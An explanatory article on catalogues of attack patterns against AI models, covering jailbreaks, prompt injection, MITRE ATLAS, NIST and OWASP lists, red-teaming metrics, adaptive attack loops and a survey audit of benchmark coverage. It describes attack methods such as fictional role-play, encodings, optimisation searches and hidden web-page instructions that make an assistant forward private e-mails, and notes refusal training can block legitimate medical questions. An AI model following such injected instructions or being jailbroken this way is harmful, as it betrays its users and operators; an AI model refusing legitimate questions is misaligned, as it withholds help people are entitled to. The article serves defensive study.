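# Catalogues of attack patterns in AI safety testing: why defenders keep them and how far they protect against new attacks

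## What is a catalogue of attack patterns?

A catalogue of attack patterns is an organised collection of the techniques people use to make an AI system do something its developers have tried to prevent. Most of these systems are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out tasks with software tools. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and some users try to get the help anyway. These users usually reuse techniques that worked before, on other models or for other requests. Because the techniques recur, defenders can collect them, name them and try them on new models. It is harder to tell how far a catalogue protects against techniques that nobody has collected yet.

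### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving forbidden help. Commercial models usually have several, in layers. Access limits determine who may use the model or its more dangerous functions. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, may then screen incoming text. The main model has had refusal training, in which developers reward it for declining harmful requests. It also works under a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer or the company deploying the model places before the user's words. An output classifier may then screen the answer. Finally, staff or software monitor past traffic for signs of misuse and suspend accounts. Each layer can also produce false positives, harmless requests that it blocks, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose.

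The layers matter when listing attacks because many attacks work against one layer but not the next. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks by the layer each one gets past. Persuasion and deception work on the model's trained refusals, disguised text works on input filters, and attacks through images or sound exploit safety measures built only for text. If an input classifier misses a disguised request, the main model may still refuse it, or the output classifier may block the response.

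A jailbreak is a way for the person typing to get a model to give help its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the interests of its user or operator. The person typing may therefore be the victim of the attack. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page, and the assistant might forward private e-mails because of an instruction hidden in the page.

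Organisations use these terms differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The US non-profit MITRE uses "prompt injection" more broadly in ATLAS, its knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Its *Direct* entry covers prompts that an attacker enters as the model's user, and its *Indirect* entry covers instructions that arrive through a separate channel, such as a database or website. Only the indirect kind matches the narrow sense given above. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* entry is also broad, covering attackers who modify the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) as well as those who only write prompts.

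### Patterns and instances

Suppose a bakery instructs its chatbot never to give out the recipe for its lemon cake. A customer asks for the recipe and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for a short story in which a retired baker teaches her grandson to make the cake, and the chatbot writes one that includes the quantities and the oven temperature. The second request is an attack instance, which is one concrete prompt or conversation that carries out an attack. The attack pattern is the reusable mechanism behind it, in this case moving a refused request into fiction. Asking for the recipe in a radio play about a cookery school would be a new instance of the same pattern.

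A filter that stores the customer's exact words will stop that message and little else. A defence that recognises the pattern should stop the radio play too, though it may also refuse a customer who honestly wants a story about bakers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, encountered the same distinction when it began to design a jailbreak test. Each mechanism can take many surface forms, so MLCommons's method first fixes the list of mechanisms, then assigns every instance to exactly one entry, and then generates several variants of each.

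In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) place fictional role-play among attacks that exploit competing objectives. These attacks set the model's strong trained tendency to follow the user's instructions against its refusal training. They contrast this with mismatched generalisation, where the refusal training did not cover the input but the model can still understand it, as with unusual encodings and translation into less common languages. In optimisation-based attacks, a program searches for input text that makes a compliant answer more likely.

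Attack patterns that share a mechanism form a family, and families help describe how far a defence generalises. Within-family generalisation is protection against new variants of a known pattern, while cross-family generalisation is protection against patterns the defence wasn't trained on. If the bakery trains its chatbot on examples of the short-story attack and it then resists the radio play, it has generalised within the family. Resisting a request in an obscure cipher after the same training would be cross-family generalisation, which would be much more surprising.

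### Four forms of catalogue

The word "catalogue" covers collections with quite different purposes. A taxonomy names and sorts attack patterns but can't itself be used as an attack. It gives people a common vocabulary and lets testers state which classes of attack a test included and left out. Without one, as MLCommons points out, different organisations test against different, unstated sets of attacks, and none can easily justify a claim of coverage to an auditor.

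A corpus of recorded prompts contains individual attacks. One example is InjecAgent, which has 1,054 cases of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, according to Iyer and colleagues. A developer can replay a corpus against a model or use it to train a classifier. But a corpus becomes less useful over time. A prompt tuned to one model's behavior may fail on its successor for reasons that have little to do with better safeguards. And once developers have trained on a public corpus, a good result on it may reflect little more than that training.

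An attack library contains code that generates new instances of its attack patterns for a given target model and a request the model should refuse. A tester can therefore use the same library on a later model and get attacks fitted to that model. HarmBench, a widely used research benchmark, pairs 18 attack methods with 510 harmful behaviours that the methods try to elicit. Someone has to maintain the code and pay for the computation, which is perhaps why libraries contain far fewer patterns than taxonomies do.

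An incident log records what attackers did outside the laboratory. ATLAS has long included such case studies. MITRE (2023) cited one in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. Laboratory testing can't provide this information, because attackers may never use a technique that works in a paper and may do most of their damage with a crude one. But a log can include only what somebody noticed and was willing to report, and a successful jailbreak in a private chat may have no victim to report it.

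Most large collections mix the forms. ATLAS is a taxonomy with an incident log attached, and in 2023 its team also released plugins that run some of its techniques through Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers.

### How testers score an attack

Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it, either on its owner's behalf or in the public interest. Red teamers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help. A human or an automated judge decides what counts as success, and the rate will be higher if the judge accepts any answer that isn't a refusal than if it checks whether the answer was of any use.

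It also matters whether success is counted per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker who makes *n* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2% per attempt, a hundred attempts give about an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a low success rate per attempt can become a high success rate per determined attacker.

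Some jailbreaks work for only a single request. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests in a domain, such as most of the questions a person would need answered to carry out a particular cyberattack. Studies set different thresholds for "many", so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak, or to have found none, means little without the threshold. Universality is different from transferability, which is Vassilev and colleagues' term for an attack also working on models other than the one it was found on. Attackers may be able to develop transferable attacks on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect, and then use them against closed models.

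In a fixed-list test, the tester chooses the attacks in advance and does not change them in response to the model. The main advantage is that others can repeat the test. MLCommons wants attacks that anyone can regenerate exactly, each a single message that does not depend on earlier ones. It tests every system with and without the attack and uses the difference between the two results to measure the harm the attack does.

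In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker revises the attack according to how the target or its defence responds. A person can do this by hand, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe an automated version that uses three models in a loop. One model writes a candidate jailbreak, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer, which the first model uses to improve its next candidate. The loop needs no human to refine the prompts and no access to the target beyond sending it messages. A catalogue can supply the starting point for an adaptive attack, but the attack's final form depends on the target.

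### From software security to AI

Catalogues of attacks are older than language models. The US Department of Homeland Security first released the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) in 2007, according to WordDisk's *Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification*, and MITRE now supports it. The idea of an attack pattern came from software engineering, where a "design pattern" is a reusable solution to a common problem. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes attack patterns as the same concept applied in a destructive context. Each pattern sets out the common features of the ways adversaries exploit a known weakness, and analysts derive it by closely studying specific real exploits.

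MITRE's other list, ATT&CK, concentrates on what intruders do. Each column is a tactic, an aim the attacker has at some stage of an operation, and lists the techniques that serve it. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations", and its entries link to named groups of attackers and their campaigns. The October 2026 release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an entry for a campaign in which attackers used AI assistance to breach Mexican government infrastructure (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

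MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, using the same grid of tactics and techniques for attacks on AI systems. ATLAS has grown quickly. In autumn 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies. By August 2026, the security company Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, citing ATLAS, gave 101 techniques, and EC-Council, a training company, gives 57 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, attribute part of the growth to threats against language models and AI agents, and report that the team now publishes monthly releases. Each technique now has a maturity level. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so a defender with little time can separate these entries from those with stronger evidence of use.

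OWASP, an open community for software security, publishes a ranking of ten risks for people who build applications on language models. OWASP (2026) issued the current edition in August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one OWASP tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed in first place, ahead of disclosing sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more tools and permissions than it should have. The list is only partly a catalogue of attacks, since some entries, such as misinformation, need no attacker.

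The most careful definitions are in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as its report AI 100-2. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it adds misuse, a goal that older security taxonomies did not need to include, in which the attacker wants the system to work properly but for a purpose its owner has ruled out.

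| List | Latest edition | Size | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEC | Version 3.9 | 512 attack patterns in version 2.11 (2017) | Cyber Compliance Watch for the version, MITRE for the size |
| ATT&CK | Version 20, October 2026 | 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems | MITRE |
| ATLAS | Monthly releases; count of August 2026 | 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques | Expel |
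| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition | 10 risks | OWASP |
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | 23 numbered attack classes, 13 of them for generative AI | Vassilev and colleagues |

These sizes are a poor guide to how finely each list divides jailbreaks. ATLAS treats jailbreaking as one technique. The NIST index puts it under a single number, the one for direct prompting attacks, and mentions role-play, encodings and the rest only in the accompanying text. That is enough detail for a company deciding which risks to plan for, but building a classifier or testing a model requires much finer divisions. AI researchers have drawn these up separately. In the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, 316 of the 507 entries concern jailbreaking.

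## Why would a defender need to know the attacks?

A developer who adds a safeguard to a model is making a claim about people who will try to defeat it. The case for studying attacks starts there, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The inputs that matter to a safeguard are ones an adversary chooses, so ordinary traffic does not test it.
2. Nobody can yet derive all the inputs that defeat a safeguard from the model's specification or its weights.
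3. Test inputs must therefore come from past attacks or from a search for new ones.

The argument holds up fairly well, but it is an argument about testing, and that limits what follows from it.

### Why ordinary traffic is a poor test

Suppose a company reviews a million ordinary conversations with its assistant and finds no forbidden help. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here means three in a million. But that estimate covers only further conversations of the same kind, whereas an attacker who finds a rare input that elicits forbidden help can send it every time.

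Attackers can also keep trying. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The model resisted repeated attempts better than that, but hardly well enough to rely on.

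*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) measures a defence against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how the defence works and has no artificial limit on computing power. The traffic of a large public service already contains plenty of attacks, but somebody has to know what attacks look like to recognise them among the rest.

### Can anyone work out the failing inputs in advance?

Nobody can calculate what will make a language model fail the way engineers can calculate, from a bridge's drawings, roughly what load will break it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the enormous number of possible inputs and outputs, the randomness of text generation, and the low probability of many harmful answers. Its method computes a lower bound on the probability of harmful output for one fixed prompt, so someone still has to choose the prompt.

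*BEAVER* (2025) is more optimistic and presents sound verification of a model's output distribution as practical. That would cover every answer a model might give, but an attacker can choose what to ask. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies proofs to classifiers that screen for harmful text. It certifies regions of a classifier's internal activations, the numbers the classifier computes while reading, and it finds those regions from harmful samples that somebody supplies. The proof covers only the classifier's final stage, and any gap it finds is a point in activation space that nobody can turn back into a prompt.

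Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a complete solution is impossible in principle. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and an exact guard as a program that blocks all of them and passes everything else. They assume the model can produce any finite string, so an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. No algorithm can do this for a policy such as "no program that does harm when run", for much the same reason that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt.

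Their proof also implies that correcting a finite list of known failures cannot make a guard for such a policy exact. If the guard made only finitely many mistakes, an engineer could add them all to it as exceptions and get an exact guard. The theorem rules out an exact guard, so the guard must make infinitely many mistakes.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related result with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to open. An input filter has to use much less computation than the model, since otherwise the developer might as well use the filter in the model's place. The filter therefore can't open the puzzle in time, and can't tell it from a harmless prompt.

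These theorems give the second premise less support than one might expect. Amer and colleagues assume outputs of unlimited length, while real services cap them. They acknowledge that exact enforcement is possible when outputs are bounded, and their result sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in practice. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. But the premise is only about what is possible so far, and the practical evidence is enough to support it, because none of the verification methods above produces a list of the prompts that break a model.

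### A strong claim and a weak claim

Someone could take the argument to show that defence is impossible without knowledge of attacks (the strong claim). The weak claim is that such knowledge improves defence or reduces the resources it needs.

The premises don't establish the strong claim, because none of them concerns how to build a safeguard. A safeguard may be sound even if nobody has ever tried to break it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector built without jailbreak samples or information about the type of attack. The detector reads the model's intermediate activations and uses a small set of harmless and plainly malicious prompts as reference points. So defenders can build this kind of defence without a catalogue of jailbreaks.

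The detector's designers still needed jailbreaks to test it. They report an evasion rate, which is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector misses. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time against the model alone and the detector catches 90% of the attempts, the evasion rate is 6%. Measuring either factor requires attacks, and the designers generated theirs with known methods, including one they adapted to the detector.

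Justified confidence in a safeguard therefore comes close to requiring that someone test it against attacks. Those attacks need not come from a catalogue, since a tester could in principle search for new ones from scratch, but a catalogue mostly saves money. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests defences with public jailbreaks that nobody has tuned to the defence being tested. A developer whose defence fails this cheap test can fix the problem before paying for an adaptive attack.

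### What defenders do with the knowledge

How much a defender needs a list of attacks depends on what it is for. For testing, the list provides a minimum set of attacks to try and a starting point for finding others. For training, developers turn known attacks into examples of requests the model should refuse. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a "baseline defense". It warns that developers can end up patching one attack after another, that the training may fail against novel attacks, and that it can make models refuse legitimate medical questions.

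Knowing the attacks also helps staff recognise them in live traffic. The Forum notes that classifiers can miss a malicious request if the attacker splits it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. A monitoring team that doesn't know this pattern may read each message separately, instead of comparing accounts, and find nothing wrong.

Finally, a defender can use a catalogue to check that old holes stay closed. In ordinary computer security, auditors routinely do this through vulnerability assessments, which look for a known set of problems. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) describes the purpose of these assessments as confirming a baseline, with no expectation of discovering anything new. AI developers have particular reason to do this because they keep replacing their models, and a safeguard may not carry over. For example,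 simple classifiers that read a model's activations generally need retraining for each new version. A catalogue is hardest to replace for this use because a fresh search might rediscover an old hole, but if it finds nothing, the hole may still be open.

### Ranum's objection

The best-known criticism of cataloguing attacks is older than language models. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum (2005) ranked "Enumerating Badness" second and "Penetrate and Patch" third. Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in 1994, was objecting to products such as antivirus software, which compare whatever arrives with a list of known threats.

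His main argument was that it would be far easier to list the legitimate programs on a computer, and let nothing else run, than to list the threats. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, while a typical antivirus package knew of more than 75,000 viruses and hundreds of new threats appeared each month. He had done something similar for an online bank. Its system checked each web request against a complete list of correctly formed addresses and sent any that didn't match to a harmless server, so the bank did not need to know what the next attack would look like.

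Marcus Ranum used "Penetrate and Patch" to mean attacking one's own system, fixing the flaws found, and repeating the process. He argued that if this worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of patches. He preferred programs designed so that a failure in one part could not spread to the others.

No one can list in advance every request a general assistant should permit. People ask it to explain tax forms, write wedding speeches and find errors in code, and tomorrow someone will ask for something harmless that nobody has asked for before. Ranum seems to have accepted this limit. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced by Quest (2005), in *Hacking*, he agreed that denying everything by default would not work for a service provider, and said he had never claimed it would. Schneier (2011), in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, similarly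 wrote that lists of what is permitted suit office doors and the computers in hotel lobbies, while lists of what is forbidden suit places such as casinos, which admit everyone except the few people in their black book. A general assistant is closer to a casino, because it has to accept most of the requests it receives.

Whether the bakery from the previous section needs to know the attacks depends on how its chatbot takes input. The bakery could replace free text with buttons for opening hours, allergens and orders, each leading to a prewritten answer. No story about a grandson would then get the recipe out, and the bakery could ignore the literature on jailbreaks. If it keeps free text and uses a classifier to pass only questions about the bakery, it loses this guarantee. Web addresses have a fixed form, so Ranum's bank could check them exactly. The classifier has to judge what a message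 is about, and a story about a retired baker is arguably about the bakery.

Ranum's numerical argument also works better against lists of instances than against lists of patterns. The 75,000 viruses were individual items, whereas one entry in a taxonomy of jailbreaks may cover any number of prompts. That makes the list manageable, but something new still gets past until somebody updates it, which he saw as the mark of a bad design.

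Errata Security replied to "Penetrate and Patch" that software would run out of bugs only if developers stopped writing new software. It added that good testers treat a flaw as evidence about the design, so if they guess one user's password, the remedy is a better password policy for everyone. People who test language models can give the same reply if they act on their findings in this way. A developer who only adds each successful jailbreak to the training data is doing what Ranum complained of.

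The history of SQL injection, an old attack on websites, also supports him. Attackers typed database commands into boxes meant for names or search terms, and the database carried them out. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the parameterised query solved this problem, rather than better recognition of malicious text. A parameterised query fixes the structure of a command before the user's text goes in, so the database can't treat the text as part of the command. They see no equivalent inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. Even so, the designers of the parameterised query probably had to understand the attack pattern of slipping commands into text boxes, though they had no use for a list of 75,000 instances.

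### Removing the dangerous knowledge

Defenders can also make an attack's form irrelevant by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* observes that jailbreaks may look very different but mostly draw out similar answers, rooted in the same harmful knowledge. The paper tests unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. With only 100 training samples, unlearning cut the attack success rate on harmful questions outside the training set from over 70% to under 10%.

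Unlearning may remove less than this result suggests. *JPU* (2026) finds that models still have working "jailbreak paths" after the harmful knowledge has supposedly been removed, and its remedy uses a diverse set of attacks to expose those paths. Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it, which often brings unlearned knowledge back quickly.

Keeping the knowledge out from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. The researchers then tried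 to put the knowledge back by training the models further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing a subject during training, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining to recover the subject as a model protected only by data filtering.

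These results are impressive, and filtering may be the best defence for open-weight models, because users can delete the input and output classifiers. It still relies on a list of dangerous subjects, but these probably change more slowly than attacks.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge has two large drawbacks. First, much of that knowledge is also useful. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the biology behind a vaccine may also help someone modify a pathogen, and that removing all such material would make models much less useful to scientists and to people who defend computer systems. Second, filtering can remove harmless material too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit in otherwise good documents, which is a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

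The other gap is that a model can use knowledge it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still exploit dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. They learned this by attacking their own models, as we would expect from the original argument. Some attacks also need no dangerous knowledge. For example, an assistant only needs to know how to send e-mail to obey a hidden instruction to forward private messages.

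### Limiting what the model can reach

Developers can also restrict who uses a model and what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes tiers of access in which, for example, verified medical researchers get a version with fewer restrictions. Restricting access reduces the number of likely attackers, but it doesn't help with an assistant meant for the general public. Limits on the model's actions are more promising, because they make Ranum's preferred method of listing what is permitted practical again. Nobody can list every permitted request to a general assistant, but developers can often list the actions an agent may take while carrying one out.

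In such a design, a separate program checks each action before it happens and stops any that break its rules, whatever the model has read or concluded. Amer and colleagues show that the program can exactly enforce a rule that names the harmful actions, provided it sees every action and can stop each one. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage for ordinary code that checks a model's replies. In its tests, an automated adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while the code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This rule was unusually easy to enforce, though, because the defender knew exactly which secrets to protect, whereas nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

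The main limit of these designs is that they work by stopping actions. If a user wants dangerous instructions, the text itself does the harm, and there may be no further action to stop. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for agents regardless of how the model behaves, but it too covers only properties that can be stated in terms of actions and the state of the system. It also describes one way its proof can go wrong. If the field that a safety rule checks is always empty, the rule is trivially true, and the verifier can approve a system that monitors nothing.

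So these designs also need testing, and Narisetty and colleagues complain that the designs' developers have mostly used fixed-list tests. They ran an adaptive attack on one design, Progent, which checks every use of a software tool against a set of rules. With a small open-weight model as the agent, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded less often against Progent, 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under the standard attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

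This is thin evidence. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, they tested one weak model, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. They also suspect that their attack was poor, because the wording that disguised the malicious action may have made the agent less inclined to carry it out. But they knew which part of Progent to attack. Its rules are fixed code, but a language model writes and updates them, so the attack tried to persuade that model to allow the malicious action. They did not try an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules already allow, which they name as the next experiment.

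## How are the lists built, and what do they leave out?

Most public catalogues of attacks start from research papers. The largest survey so far appears to be by Iyer and colleagues, who drew on 932 papers published between early 2023 and April 2026, compared with between 50 and 150 in earlier surveys. They wanted a taxonomy of everything in the 932 papers and a way to check how much of it the public benchmarks test.

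### From papers to a taxonomy

The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read each paper and list every named attack in it, with a description and a note of whether the paper claimed the attack as its own. They told it to include only attacks on a finished model in use, and to skip defences, attacks on training, and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks". It found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers and none in the other 69.

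Many of the mentions were repeats. After standardising spelling and merging aliases, the researchers had 2,521 groups. They sorted more than 50 clusters of names by hand, because software that merges similar names may also merge a general approach with one method that uses it. The worst case was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an optimisation-based attack from 2023, which had 29 names across 376 papers. AutoDAN, another automated method, had 11 names across 259 papers. A developer who built a test suite by collecting names could include one attack many times and believe the suite was broad.

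The researchers wrote the taxonomy themselves, then had Gemini assign each group to a leaf, one of the taxonomy's most specific entries. For 95% of the groups, the name alone did not match any leaf, so the assignment depended on a judgement about the attack's description. Another 161 groups did not fit any leaf, and the researchers dropped them after deciding that they were not attacks or fell outside the survey's scope.

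Of the 507 leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker might do. One of these covers malicious instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Including such attacks is sensible, but it means that 507 is not a count of attacks found in the survey. The total also includes 77 leaves for methods of finding attacks, such as GCG, rather than for the attacks those methods produce.

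### How an attack gets its place on the grid

To compare the taxonomy with the benchmarks, Iyer and colleagues also sorted the leaves into a grid of four targets by six techniques. Each leaf goes into exactly one cell.

The row depends on what the attacker wants. The four rows come from STRIDE, an older checklist of threats to software:

- safety bypass, where the attacker wants forbidden text;
- system and tool hijacking, where the attacker wants the AI system to do something, such as delete a file;
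- information exfiltration, where the attacker wants private data;
- service disruption, where the attacker wants to make the system slow, expensive or useless.

The first two rows differ in whether the attack succeeds through text or through an action. For example, getting a model to write malware is a safety bypass, while getting it to run the malware is hijacking.

An attack's column depends on which layer of defence it gets past. Persuasion gets past trained refusals, obfuscation gets past input filters, and cross-modal attacks get past safety measures that cover only text. An attack is "instructional" if it would fail against a model that always ranked its instructions correctly, with the developer's above the user's. Indirect injection, which is prompt injection in the narrow sense, would fail against a model that could reliably tell outside material from its user's instructions. Attacks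 on model internals interfere with how the model computes its answer, and some of them need access to the weights.

GCG, for example, produces strange strings of text that get past input filters, so it goes under safety bypass by obfuscation.

The case of the bakery customer who got the lemon cake recipe by asking for a short story is harder to place. It belongs in the persuasion column, but the row could be safety bypass, because the chatbot only wrote some text, or information exfiltration, because the recipe was secret. Two of the people who checked the classifications had similar trouble. They independently coded 15 cases of information disclosure and put six in different cells.

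The grid below gives the number of leaves in each cell. A cell is bold if at least one of the three main benchmarks tests it.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
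| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

### How much do the benchmarks test?

Safety bypass accounts for 377 of the 507 leaves, or 74%, but its share of the distinct attacks in each half-year's papers fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while the share for hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. This is probably because more AI systems can now use tools, which gives attackers something to hijack.

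The three main benchmarks in the audit are HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks in simulated settings such as an office or a bank. HarmBench tests four cells, all in the safety bypass row, and two of them only lightly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test indirect injection aimed at hijacking a system or stealing data. The coverage table by Iyer and colleagues puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells and HarmBench in separate ones, although they write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common.

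Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the two that HarmBench tests lightly. Iyer and colleagues also checked three other well-known jailbreak benchmarks, which covered no additional cells.

No benchmark in the audit tests service disruption. Iyer and colleagues cite one published attack that makes models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning text while still answering correctly. A benchmark that scores only the answer would miss this. Another attack cut a service's capacity to 1% with five requests a minute. To detect attacks like these, a benchmark would have to record time and cost. The model internals column is also untested, because a benchmark that only sends prompts can't interfere with a model's computation.

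Whether 6 out of 24 is alarming depends on how much each cell matters. The count gives service disruption by obfuscation, which has one leaf, the same weight as safety bypass by obfuscation, which has 125. Weighting the cells by their leaves raises coverage to about 80%, because the tested cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer the unweighted count because the number of leaves reflects what researchers chose to study and is little guide to danger. A neglected threat would get a low weight because people had neglected it. This is a fair objection to weighting by leaves, but it doesn't justify equal weights, since nobody has shown that the 24 cells are equally dangerous.

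The 80% figure is also too generous because a benchmark gets credit for a whole cell even if it tests only a few of the attacks in it. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 leaves, but it has only 18 attack methods, so it must leave most of those leaves untested. Good weights would need evidence of how often each kind of attack happens outside the laboratory and how much damage it does, and incident logs are still too patchy to provide this.

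One of the six tested cells, for attacks that steal information by indirect injection, contains no leaves, although 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases test such attacks. The web page that makes an assistant forward private e-mails would also belong there. The surveyed papers probably do describe such attacks, but the taxonomy lists them under hijacking because sending an e-mail is an action. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge something similar in the service disruption row, where the cross-modal cell is empty even though their papers include attacks that use video to make a model produce far too much text. An empty cell may therefore mean only that its attacks were sorted into another cell.

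### Are researchers still finding new attacks?

The share of new attacks in recent papers might help defenders judge how complete the list is. Iyer and colleagues report that papers claim 1,173 of the 6,366 attacks they mention as their own, an apparent novelty rate of about 18%. They take this to mean that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy.

The novelty rate depends on how many old attacks papers mention, so it doesn't measure how original the new ones are. The 6,366 mentions include every old attack that a paper cites or uses for comparison. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four others has a novelty rate of 20%, however original its attack may be. If we count groups instead of mentions, 1,133 of the 2,521, or 45%, are attacks that some paper claims to have introduced. This figure is an upper bound, because the researchers corrected 33 false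 claims of novelty but could not detect any that no other paper contradicted.

Of the attacks mentioned in papers, the share claimed as new fell from 27% in late 2023 to 15% in late 2024, then rose to 20% in early 2026. Papers from late 2024 mentioned an average of about eight attacks and claimed 1.2 as new, while those from early 2026 mentioned just under seven and claimed 1.4. These figures show no sign that researchers are running out of attacks to publish. However, authors have an incentive to present a variation as a new attack, and the figures don't show how many of the new attacks recombine old ones.

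### How reliable is the audit?

Iyer and colleagues checked their classifications more thoroughly than most surveys do. Human experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's classifications and judged 92% of them correct. Two experts also classified 115 attacks independently and agreed on the cell for 86.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same 200 cases, chose the same row as Gemini in 94.5% of them and the same cell in 80.5%.

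The 92% figure partly depends on how strict the reviewer is. One expert accepted 92% of the classifications and the other only 72%, mostly because the second wanted the most specific leaf available. This difference matters more to anyone who wants to use the 507 leaves as a checklist than to the benchmark audit, where it matters little because the audit relies on cells and the researchers read each benchmark's documentation themselves.

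The check on extraction is more worrying. An expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks, of which Gemini had extracted 76. The nine it missed were all lesser-known attacks, even where the paper described them as fully as the famous ones. A catalogue built this way is therefore weakest on obscure attacks, which defenders are also least likely to know about already.

Another limitation is that all the papers came from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems and does not publish its criteria for including a paper. To check coverage, Iyer and colleagues took 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey and found only 8 of them in their collection. They say that the techniques from the other 18 still appear in the taxonomy because papers in the collection cite them. This suggests that the taxonomy covers well-cited attacks, but an attack that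 nobody has cited could not get in this way.

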